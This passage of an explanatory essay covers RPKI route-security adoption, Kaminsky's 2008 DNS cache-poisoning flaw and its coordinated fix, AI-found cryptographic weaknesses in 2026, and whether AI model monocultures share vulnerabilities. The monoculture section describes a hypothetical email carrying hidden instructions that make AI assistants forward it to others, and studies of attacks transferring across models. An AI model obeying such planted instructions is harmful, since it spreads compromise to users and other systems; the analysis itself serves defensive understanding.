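Kentik adds that Chinese carriers have caused no major route leaks since China Telecom joined MANRS in late 2020. China had signed records for almost none of its addresses until 2026, so signing can't explain this. Signing also protects Chinese addresses from other networks' mistakes without making Chinese networks check anything. A more likely reason is better filtering by Chinese carriers, perhaps with help from checks elsewhere.

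### How much of the internet is protected

Reports from 2026 give very different figures for the use of RPKI, mainly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4 routes that match a signed record | 60.3% | February 2026 |
| All routes, including IPv6, with a signed record | 67.2% | July 2026 |
| Test points behind networks that reject invalid routes | 26.6% | February 2026 |
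| Networks that invalid test routes could not reach | 13.5% | From May 2025 |
| Networks that check routes themselves | 5.2% | From May 2025 |

The first and third figures come from Hermoso, who works for APNIC, and the second comes from Hurricane Electric via Ipregistry. The last two follow from the results of *RScope* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *RScope* examined 21,827 networks and found that 2,942 were protected, of which only 1,127 appeared to do the checking themselves.

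Researchers can easily measure who signs because the records are public. They have to infer whether a network's routers check, because nobody outside the network can see it. Hlavacek and his colleagues list estimates from 2021 that range from 0.6 to 25 per cent. The highest came from APNIC, which uses online advertisements to test whether people's computers can reach an address with an invalid route. That method also counts people who are protected only because their provider's provider checks, so it measures protection more than adoption.

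Ipregistry wrote in 2026 that only 12.3 per cent of networks have full protection and 36.2 per cent do no checking at all. These often-quoted figures come from data that Li and colleagues collected between late 2021 and September 2023 for the RoVista study. Ipregistry took them from a survey by Servillo and colleagues, who had taken them from that study. The remaining half of the networks rejected some invalid routes and accepted others.

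RoVista's method was clever but fragile. The researchers looked for computers that number all their outgoing packets in a single sequence. They tricked a server at an address with an invalid route into contacting one of these computers, then measured how far the computer's numbering advanced. If the computer's replies could not reach the server, the server tried again after a few seconds and the numbering jumped a second time, a sign that the network was rejecting the invalid route. Hlavacek and his colleagues objected that few computers still number packets this way and that other traffic would distort the count. The RoVista team had tried to limit such errors by testing several computers in each network. The method also needs invalid routes to test with, and the number available fell from 40–50 to about five as more carriers rejected them.

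The RScope team therefore announced a block of its own addresses and ran the server that held the records for it. The team gave one validator a record that made the announcement invalid and gave every other validator the correct one. Any network that then lost contact with the team's addresses must have been relying on that one validator, either directly or through a provider. The team used timing to tell these two cases apart. Networks behind the same provider lost contact together, while networks that checked for themselves lost contact at different moments, because each router fetches its list from the validator on its own schedule.

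The team's slides say that about 74 per cent of the 5,000 largest networks check for themselves, but that percentage must refer to some smaller group. Seventy-four per cent of 5,000 would be 3,700 networks, more than three times as many as the study found in total.

The low counts of networks understate the protection, because a small college and a global carrier each count as one. Kentik finds that invalid routes now rarely reach more than a third of the internet. But the high counts of signed routes overstate the protection, because signing a route protects it only where networks check it. In APNIC's own region, only 13.2 per cent of test points were behind such checks in February.

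### New ways to fail

As more networks reject invalid routes, a wrong record does more damage. In January 2024 a hacker found the leaked password, "ripeadmin", for the registry account of Orange España, a large Spanish provider. He changed the company's records so that many of its genuine routes became invalid, and the share of networks carrying one of them fell below 20 per cent. Madory and Snijders point out that this attack worked only because so many networks now reject invalid routes. North Korea accidentally took the whole country offline when it signed incorrect records for its four blocks of addresses.

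Validators are another weak point. In the RScope study, 52 per cent of the networks that checked routes themselves relied on a single validator, although the technical guidance recommends several. Only 14 per cent used validators in more than one network. If a network's only validator stops supplying data, its routers eventually treat every route as unknown and accept it. Traffic keeps flowing, so the operator may not notice that the protection is gone.

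Hlavacek and colleagues cite research on attacks that exploit this by keeping a validator from getting its records, so that a route it would have rejected is classed as unknown instead. They also cite work on RPKI's dependence on the Domain Name System, which validators use to find the servers that hold the records. Validators reach those servers over the internet, so a hijack of the right addresses could cut a validator off from the records that would expose the hijack.

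Changes to RPKI's signed records have added little to routing traffic. Each change can make routers re-evaluate their routes and send new announcements, which might have overloaded the system as RPKI grew. Quinzi, in *Do RPKI Updates Affect the Internet's Stability?*, examined eleven years of data and found that such changes accounted for less than 1 per cent of BGP updates.

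## Coordinated repair under time pressure: DNS in 2008 and cryptography in 2026

Secure routing spread slowly because tens of thousands of networks each had to decide to adopt it. In July 2008, engineers had to repair another basic internet protocol, the Domain Name System (DNS), within weeks, and they mostly succeeded. DNS turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and the security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a fast way to corrupt it. He told the people who could fix the flaw months before he told the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. In 2026, AI companies took the same approach to flaws in cryptography, but the repair was harder to organise.

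### How DNS stores its answers

Suppose a bank has the website www.example.com. A customer's computer requests the site's IP address from a *resolver*, a server that the customer's internet provider usually runs. If the resolver does not have the address, it queries one of the root servers. The root server refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the bank's own name server. The resolver stores that server's answer for as long as the server specifies, from seconds to days, and gives it to every computer that requests it.

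In *cache poisoning*, an attacker gets a false answer into that store and can then send all those people to his own server. Paul Mockapetris, who designed DNS in 1983, recalled cases from as early as 1989, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

The resolver accepts the first reply that matches its request, so an attacker has to answer before the bank's server does. He also has to guess the request's 16-bit identifier, which the reply must repeat and which has 65,536 possible values. He can trigger the request himself, for example by sending an email that makes the provider's mail server look up a name, and then send many guesses while the real reply is on its way. With 100 guesses, his chance of success is about 1 in 655. If he fails, the resolver stores the true answer, and he has to wait for it to expire before trying again. At one attempt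 a day, he would need about 655 days on average.

### Kaminsky's shortcut

Early in 2008, while looking for a faster way to deliver video, Kaminsky realised that the attacker does not have to wait for a stored answer to expire. Kaminsky (2008) explained in *Black Ops 2008* that the attacker can ask for 1.example.com, then 2.example.com, then 3.example.com. These names don't exist, so the resolver has no stored answer for any of them, and each question starts a new race between the forged reply and the real one.

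If the attacker wins the race for 83.example.com, a name nobody visits, the forged reply can refer the resolver to another server, www.example.com, and supply the attacker's address for it. The resolver accepts this address because the reply appears to come from the server responsible for every name ending in example.com. From then on, it sends the bank's customers to the attacker. The same trick worked against .com as a whole. Kaminsky's test attacks took as little as ten seconds.

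The damage could go well beyond fake websites. An attacker could intercept email, including password-reset messages. He might even obtain a genuine security certificate for the bank's name, since the companies that issue certificates often checked an applicant by sending an email or visiting the website, and both checks relied on DNS.

Kaminsky telephoned Paul Vixie, president of the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), the non-profit that maintained BIND, the most widely used DNS program. Vixie understood the problem within 20 seconds and ran out of objections 20 seconds later. He then asked Kaminsky never to describe it over an insecure mobile phone again.

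### A repair that hid the flaw

CERT/CC learned of the flaw on 19 March. On 31 March a small group of DNS specialists, government officials and engineers from the main vendors met at Microsoft's campus near Seattle, and some flew in without knowing what the problem was. CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors over encrypted email, as Faber (2008) recounted in *Responsible Disclosure*, a CERT/CC case study. In its first message, CERT/CC gave no details and tried to find out which vendors had written their own DNS software. It explained the flaw and the timetable in a second message.

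The vendors agreed to release their patches together on 8 July, the day of Microsoft's regular monthly patches. Attackers often study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so a vendor that released its patch early would have endangered the other vendors' customers.

The repair used *ports*, the numbers that a computer uses to keep its network conversations apart. A reply has to come back to the port that sent the request. Most resolvers picked one port when they started and used it for every request, so an attacker could find it out. The patch made them pick a random port each time, which meant that a forger had to guess the port as well as the identifier. Kaminsky put the number of usable ports at between 2,500 and 32,768, depending on the software:

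65,536 × 2,500 = 163,840,000

65,536 × 32,768 = 2,147,483,648

At the same rate of guessing, an attack that had taken ten seconds would now take between seven hours and almost four days. An operator had a fair chance of noticing a flood of forged replies lasting that long, although Kaminsky conceded that a determined attacker with a fast connection might still succeed.

Random ports helped keep Kaminsky's trick secret, because the patch did not change how resolvers store answers. He told reporters only that "for undisclosed reasons, 65,000 is just not enough", according to ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008). Random ports also let a provider protect all its customers by installing the patch itself, without waiting for the bank or the operators of .com to act.

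Someone had proposed a simpler repair, a one-character code change that would have made resolvers keep a name server's address until it expired. Kaminsky rejected it because a company that moved its name server could have been unreachable for days (95 hours in Google's case), and he thought no business would install a patch with that risk.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had built random ports into his own DNS program years before Kaminsky discovered his attack. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, praised him for defending against a type of attack whose details he could not foresee. Kaminsky found that Bernstein's program and two less common ones were immune. This complicates Geer's view that only implementations can be monocultures. The short identifier was part of the protocol, so nearly every program inherited the weakness, but a few escaped because their developers had taken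 a precaution that the protocol allowed but did not require.

### Thirteen days of secrecy

Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw for 30 days after the release. Many resented this. Administrators had to decide whether to install a patch that interfered with some company firewalls, without knowing what it would protect them from. Kaminsky was also due to reveal the details at Black Hat, a large security conference, so the secrecy looked to some like a bid for publicity. Thomas Ptacek, a researcher at the company Matasano Security, publicly doubted that the flaw was serious. He changed his mind after Kaminsky explained it by telephone, but still called the request for silence unreasonable (CGISecurity, 2008, quoting The Register).

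Halvar Flake, a German researcher, made the best argument for speculating publicly about the flaw. In *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008), he supposed that an ordinary researcher would need N days to work it out and a clever criminal with money at stake would need N/4. Without public speculation, nobody learns N. If N is four days, criminals have the attack after one day, while everyone else thinks they have thirty. Flake then published his own guess, after spending a few evenings with a beginners' guide to DNS, and added that it was almost certainly wrong.

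It was close to the truth. That day, 21 July, someone at Matasano posted a full explanation on the company's blog. Matasano knew the details because Kaminsky had shared them on a call to persuade Ptacek, who had been sceptical. Ptacek removed the post and apologised, as CircleID reported, but copies had already spread.

Vixie had defended the secrecy two days earlier on a security mailing list. He asked critics whether they would have preferred full publication on the first day, when criminals could have used the attack before anyone had a patch. He added that nobody had to trust Kaminsky alone, because a group of DNS specialists had examined the flaw and put their names to the warning. Ptacek (2008) posted a reply from an unnamed security executive at a global bank, who objected that the people responsible for the flaw should not be the only judges of the repair, and that some vendors were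 not issuing patches.

Working exploits appeared on 23 July, two days after the leak, and investigators confirmed attacks by 30 July. One of the first attacks redirected some of AT&T's customers to a fake Google page full of the attacker's advertisements. Kaminsky later reported that the first outsider to find the flaw had needed about two days, so Flake was right that a capable criminal could have found it long before the deadline. But nobody has reported an attack from the thirteen days before the leak, so keeping the details secret probably helped, even though it did not guarantee safety.

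To measure how fast people installed the patch, Faber looked for resolvers that kept using the same port. When he began, 62 per cent of the servers he observed were vulnerable. The figure fell by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 points a week after that, then levelled off at around 25 per cent after a month. At those rates, roughly 45 per cent of the servers were vulnerable at the time of the leak, compared with a little over 25 per cent on the planned date in early August. The leak may therefore have exposed about a fifth of the servers, which would otherwise have been safe, though it must also have hurried some owners into patching. Some owners who patched gained little because their firewalls replaced the random ports with predictable ones.

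Faber concluded that coordinated disclosure had worked. He thought that the fourteen weeks of private work before the release had added very little risk, and that thirty days would have been enough for most owners to patch.

### The lasting repair

On the day of the release, CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) warned that random ports could not completely prevent forgery without a change to the protocol. The change engineers had in mind was DNSSEC (DNS Security Extensions), which ISC (2008) called the only long-term fix.

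With DNSSEC, the bank signs its DNS records, the operator of .com signs a record confirming the bank's key, and the operator of the root does the same for .com's key. A resolver that has the root's key can check the whole chain. A forger who guesses the identifier and the port still cannot produce the bank's signature.

Engineers had been developing DNSSEC since the 1990s, but Kaminsky ruled it out as an emergency repair because it protects only the names whose owners have signed them. The root's operators did not sign it until July 2010. By about 2024, roughly a third of internet users relied on resolvers that checked signatures, but only around one in twenty .com names was signed.

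The incentives resemble those in routing, where signing is useful only if others check the signatures, and vice versa. A mistake with DNSSEC can also make a name unreachable for everyone who checks. And the benefit has shrunk as most websites have adopted encryption, because a browser will usually warn a visitor who has reached the wrong server. The stopgap worked well enough to remove much of the pressure for the lasting repair. But in 2020 researchers showed that an attacker could often discover the random port separately, leaving only the 65,536 possible identifiers to guess.

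### The lattice results of November 2026

Most of the internet's encryption and digital signatures have long relied on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that keep both secure. Nobody has built one, but NIST published standards for replacements in 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures.

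Both rely on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In one such problem, *learning with errors*, the user picks a list of secret numbers and publishes many weighted sums of them, each with a small random error. Anyone could recover the secrets from exact sums with school algebra, but with the errors added, even the best known methods take too long to be practical.

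A full table of weights for 256 sums of 256 secrets has 65,536 entries. ML-KEM saves space by generating each table of this size from only 256 numbers, which it repeats in a fixed pattern. Cryptographers call the result a structured lattice. This makes the keys much shorter, but an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a way to exploit it that an unreleased Claude model had found. Two weeks earlier, the company had shown the work to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs a quantum computer and runs in quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed number of tables, the number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each table. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256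 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81. An exponential-time attack that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

The constants matter a great deal at the sizes people use. CIRG estimated that breaking even the weakest version of either standard this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. For n = 256, that means a multiplier of more than 15 in the exponent (1000/64). Even the best earlier attacks, which need vastly less computation, are far out of reach. Stronger versions of the standards also add more tables but keep n at 256, while the new attack gains most as n grows.

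| Type of cryptography | Effect of Anthropic's results |
|---|---|
| Structured lattices, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA | A new quantum attack that is much slower than earlier attacks at present sizes |
| Unstructured lattices | No better attack, and new proofs that support their security |
| RSA and elliptic curves | None |

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), an article on the news site CyberScoop, described the mathematics behind the two standards as only slightly weaker. That is fair for now, but CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon and did not know whether improvements would ever make it practical. Anthropic's failure to find other attacks is weaker evidence of security than a proof would be. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the model searched, so CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, what withstood attack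 and how much effort they spent.

CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Like separate computer platforms, hybrids give little protection if their parts share a flaw. One discovery could break two schemes that both rely on structured lattices, so CIRG urged NIST to standardise systems built on different mathematics. Diversity helps more here than it did with operating systems, because an attacker has to break every layer of a hybrid, not just the weakest.

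On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to speed up their move to those standards, starting with the most critical systems. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency distinguished the lattice work from other discoveries that AI companies had not published.

### The discoveries that nobody has described

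Those other discoveries affect cryptography that people already use. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had reported them privately to the government. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of classified and military systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption at once. According to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed a faster transition.

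None of them named the affected systems, so specialists started guessing, as they had in 2008. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) collected the guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, looked at which methods the NSA wanted operators to remove. He inferred that someone might have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Schneier heard from a source he trusted that P-256, one of the most common of these curves, was "broken".

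The word "broken" can mislead, because cryptographers call a system broken when someone finds an attack that takes fewer steps than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^110 would break it in this sense, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40 million years. Unless the number of steps is disclosed, people who haven't been told the details can't tell whether the discovery is only of theoretical interest or needs an urgent response.

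Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian worried that people would rush into an upgrade as large as the one for Y2K, without its years of planning and testing. Administrators had complained about the secrecy in 2008 for a similar reason. People who have to pay for a repair, and may take down important systems while making it, need to know what it is for.

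In one respect, the case for secrecy is stronger in cryptography than it was for DNS. Owners could patch most resolvers within a month, but replacing encryption takes years, so early publication would leave people exposed for much longer. Delaying publication does not, however, protect messages that spies have already recorded. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. These messages can't be repaired afterward, as a poisoned resolver can by clearing the false answer, because nobody can re-encrypt a recording that someone else holds.

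### More flaws, more patches

Cryptographic weaknesses are a small part of what AI has found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, but flaws in ordinary software do, and there are many more of them. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave large technology companies access to its Mythos model to search their own products. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that Anthropic's models found several serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which its makers then fixed. BISI argues that such models make it cheaper and faster to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them.

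Finding flaws has become faster, but testing and installing patches still takes time, and every patch can cause a failure. Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes a serious outage. An organisation that installs 100 patches a year has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one outage, and one that installs 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance. Testing less saves time but raises the risk per patch, while waiting gives attackers with similar AI models more time to find the flaws before they are patched.

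A possible example came on 17 November 2026, when a network that NSA staff use to share classified information went down. The outage affected a centre in the state of Georgia that handles intelligence on the Middle East, during a war with Iran, and staff there had to use backup systems, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026), which cited CNN. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, had caused the outage. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other people who gave the same explanation. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

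Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration all had failures in the same week, which looked like a coordinated attack. Clayton saw no sign of one (ABC News, 2026, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*), and officials found no evidence that the month's outages were linked. Banks reportedly also blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). If they were right, some of these outages had a similar cause, even though none triggered another. However, Microsoft said that its outage was not caused by AI, and nobody has published figures on how many more patches organisations now install. Clayton still expected updates to cause further disruption and asked the public to be resilient (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions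 amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*).

### Why the 2008 repair was fast, and what differed in 2026

Most of the world's resolvers ran software from a handful of suppliers. This uniformity, which Geer warned about, had spread the flaw, but it also sped up the repair because a few engineers could write patches for nearly everyone. Kaminsky credited one supplier with protecting 120 million users.

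The same is partly true of encryption in 2026. The eight companies that backed the government's call control much of the software at both ends of a web connection, and by late 2025 more than half of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare already used post-quantum key exchange. But thousands of suppliers make bank cards, industrial controllers and old company systems, and some of these products have the old methods built into their hardware.

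In 2008 the engineers also had a repair at hand, random ports, which Bernstein had used for years. The post-quantum standards likewise give defenders something to install now, which they lack for many kinds of flaw. But Schneier was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the new algorithms are relatively young. Anthropic had also published a theoretical attack on the structure behind them two days before the agencies' warning. The best feature of random ports was that one computer could adopt them alone, but the new algorithms work only if both computers in a conversation support them. In that respect the move to post-quantum cryptography resembles DNSSEC more than the patch of July 2008.

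The biggest difference is who brought people together. Nobody had authority over DNS, so Kaminsky and Vixie relied on their reputations. Microsoft provided the building, and CERT/CC, whose founders had bet twenty years earlier that people would come to trust it, provided the contacts. O'Connor (2008), in *DNS*, recalled that he went to the meeting for Microsoft as a "trusted advisor", not as a programmer. Kaminsky thought they "got lucky", and the arrangement would have failed if the person who found the flaw had known nobody or had wanted to sell it.

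CIRG played a similar role for the lattice results, and could explain its reasoning in public. The undisclosed discoveries went to the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian writes that many cryptographers regard the agency as hostile and that, as he understands it, those who know the details have promised to keep quiet. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had halted the AI companies' cryptographic research and wanted to see any future findings first. The agency's advice may be sound, but people who suspect that it already knew about the weaknesses and used them have little reason to trust its assessment of how serious they are.

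Defenders may also have less time than Kaminsky's group did. Kaminsky had apparently found the DNS flaw before anyone else, and because he kept it secret, the group had fourteen weeks after its first meeting to prepare a repair. In 2026, several AI companies reported discoveries to the government, though officials have not revealed whether any of them found the same thing. If each group with a capable model has a 5 per cent chance per month of finding a given flaw, the chance that the flaw stays secret for six months is 74 per cent with one such group and less than 5 per cent with ten.

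## Does the monoculture argument hold for AI models?

A few companies now dominate the market for *language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much as a few suppliers dominated DNS software in 2008. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies had 88 per cent of the market for models that businesses use over the internet. Businesses use language models to write software, screen job applicants and check other models' work. Whether Geer's argument applies to these models depends on what people mean by "AI monoculture".

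### Four meanings of the term

Geer thought machines formed a monoculture once so many of them shared a vulnerability that an attack could spread faster than defenders could clean it up. Only some of what people call AI monoculture fits that description.

| Situation | Example | Does Geer's threshold apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Many services depend on one provider | A provider's servers fail and its customers' chatbots all stop | No, because the failure does not spread between customers |
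| Many products use one model | A bank's help desk and a clinic's booking assistant fall for the same trick | Yes, if the attack can spread |
| Different models make the same mistakes | Rival companies' models misread the same contract | No, because the harm grows steadily with the overlap |
| One attack works on many models | The same misleading text fools models from several companies | Yes, if the attack can spread |

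Suppose an email contains hidden instructions that make an AI assistant forward it to other assistants. If every assistant were vulnerable, each compromised one would compromise three more a day. Owners clean up half of the compromised assistants each day. The attack spreads if more than a sixth of all assistants are vulnerable (3 × 1/6 = 0.5). This threshold is the same whether the vulnerable assistants run one model or ten, provided the attack works on them all.

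Products built on one model are not equally vulnerable, because companies add their own instructions and filters and let the model do different things. An assistant that cannot send email, for example, will not forward a malicious message, even if the attack works on the model. Marcus Ranum made the same objection to the monoculture argument about Windows computers.

### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

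Geer worried about shocks such as worms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm without a shock. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

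Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A correct ranking puts them in that order, and a mistaken one puts the best candidate last (2, 0, 10). Each firm's recruiter ranks them correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other recruiter, and the algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time.

If both firms use recruiters, they miss the best candidate only when both recruiters are wrong, which happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If both use the algorithm, they miss the best candidate whenever it is wrong, which happens 20 per cent of the time. In every case, one of them hires the candidate worth 2. The average total value of their hires is therefore 10.4 with recruiters (0.84 × 10 + 2) and 10 with the algorithm (0.8 × 10 + 2).

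| Choice | Average value to firm A | Average value to firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Both use the algorithm | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A and B each gain by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had.

This does not always happen. If the algorithm were right 90 per cent of the time, the total would be 11 and both firms would be better off with it. But Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that leaves both firms worse off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that firms acting selfishly in this model always achieve at least half of the best possible total. In the original example, the best total is 11.2, which is reached when only one firm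 adopts the algorithm, and the firms fall about 11 per cent short of it.

### People whom every system rejects

A shared algorithm can also harm particular people. If ten lenders each reject 30 per cent of applicants and judge them independently, all ten will reject about six applicants in a million (0.3^10). If they use the same system, all ten will reject the same 30 per cent.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) called this "outcome homogenization" and tested whether sharing components makes it worse. On standard datasets for studying fairness, sharing training data consistently made systems fail more of the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for social groups. Results were mixed for systems built on the same *foundation model*, a general-purpose model that companies adapt to their own tasks, because the method of adaptation made a large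 difference.

Raghavan later became more sceptical of the case against monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, pointed out that if 90 firms each fill one job from 100 candidates, ten people will be left without one however the firms rank them. If the firms all use the same ranking, the candidate who comes second at one firm is the next firm's first choice, because the top candidate has already been hired. A single algorithm might also make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the results follow from one ranking.

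This is a good answer when the number of places is fixed, as it often is in hiring. It is weaker for loans, because a bank can refuse everyone below a certain score and lend less.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if each firm had picked applicants at random (0.75^20). If all the firms had used one model for the same job, 75 per cent would have got no interview. Some of these exclusions were presumably correct, because the applicants were unsuited to the job.

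When the simulation let firms work down their lists until they had filled their jobs, a shared model had advantages. Applicants who got offers had more to choose from, so they ended up at firms they preferred. Sending many applications also helped less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job when the firms shared a model, but seven times as likely when they ranked people at random.

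### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also used two public collections of test results to check how often models chose the same wrong answer. The first covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the second covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 per cent of the time in the first collection and 60 per cent in the second. Random guessing among the wrong options would have produced matching answers 13 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively.

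Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the two models.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, since test writers try to make the wrong answers tempting. Strong models may also agree because the questions they still miss are unusually tricky or have a mistake in the official answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, checked for part of this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each with others in its group from different developers, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The mistakes of more accurate models were still more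 alike. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not explain much of the trend.

Later studies found similar overlap in other kinds of work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other forecasts.

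Shared mistakes become a security problem when someone can cause them on purpose. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) put language models in simulated financial markets and fed them misleading information. Prices strayed five to seven times further from their proper level than with random noise alone, because the models made similar mistakes. Two capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than two weak ones from the same company. Real markets also contain people and rules, which could dampen or amplify this effect.

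### Similar writing and similar code

The evidence is less clear for questions with no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers supposedly fell into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the answers in several ways and did not find the two clusters. They also objected that the original test was too easy because it compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests, and any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, but rewording the request reliably produced more varied answers. They left open whether the hivemind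 is real.

Computer code shows a similar mixture. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that AI coding assistants appear to be making programmers' style and implementation more uniform, while their overall approaches to a problem remain diverse. The effect on security depends on whether a flaw is in the style, the implementation or the overall approach. Two programs can solve a problem in different ways and still call the same faulty borrowed code.

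### Attacks that work on several models

Researchers have known for years that an input designed to fool one AI model often fools others. The usual tests measure how easily an attacker can defeat each model, or how many models a single attack defeats. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) instead asked how few attacks would defeat most or all of a group of models. Eight models have separate weaknesses if it takes eight attacks to defeat them all, but if one attack is enough, they are a monoculture in Geer's sense, whoever made them.

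The researchers used this measure to study *distillation*, in which developers train one model on another's output. After they trained eight varied models on output from DeepSeek-R1, the average number of attacks needed to defeat all eight fell by about a quarter. In a group of ten small models, the shared measure of resistance fell by 15 per cent, while average individual resistance fell by only 5 per cent. Testing each model separately would have missed most of the change.

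The effect varied widely between groups, and the researchers could see the inner workings of every model they attacked. Outsiders usually cannot do this with commercial models. Still, distillation is common, so a weakness in one widely copied model could reach many seemingly unrelated products.

### The case for sharing one model

A shared model is easier to repair. If a company finds a weakness in a model that it runs on its own servers, it can correct the weakness once for every product that uses the model. If ten companies each had their own model, each would have to find and correct its own version of the problem.

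An update can also deliver a new mistake to everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. A company that has published its model for anyone to download cannot correct the copies that other people run.

A single AI system may also coordinate better than several. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for a shared resource. In some runs, one AI agent (a model that can take actions) served everyone. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message one another.

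A single agent got better group results than separate agents in all four settings. When researchers had to share a limited computing budget, separate agents running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, against 64 per cent for a single agent. At a fully booked clinic where information about urgent patients arrived in pieces, separate agents succeeded for 70 per cent of patients, against 85 per cent for a single agent. In larger teams sharing a computing budget, many agents never acted. Agents arranging group orders often overrode one another's choices or finished an order before reading their messages.

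Better instructions removed some of these problems. The researchers told the clinic's agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 95 per cent of the time across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent without them.

These results are evidence against giving everyone a separate agent with no rules for working together, but not against using different models. Each team consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment varied the number of agents but not their diversity. It also measured typical results, whereas the usual argument for diversity is about rare failures. If the clinic's only agent had a serious flaw, every patient would be exposed to it.

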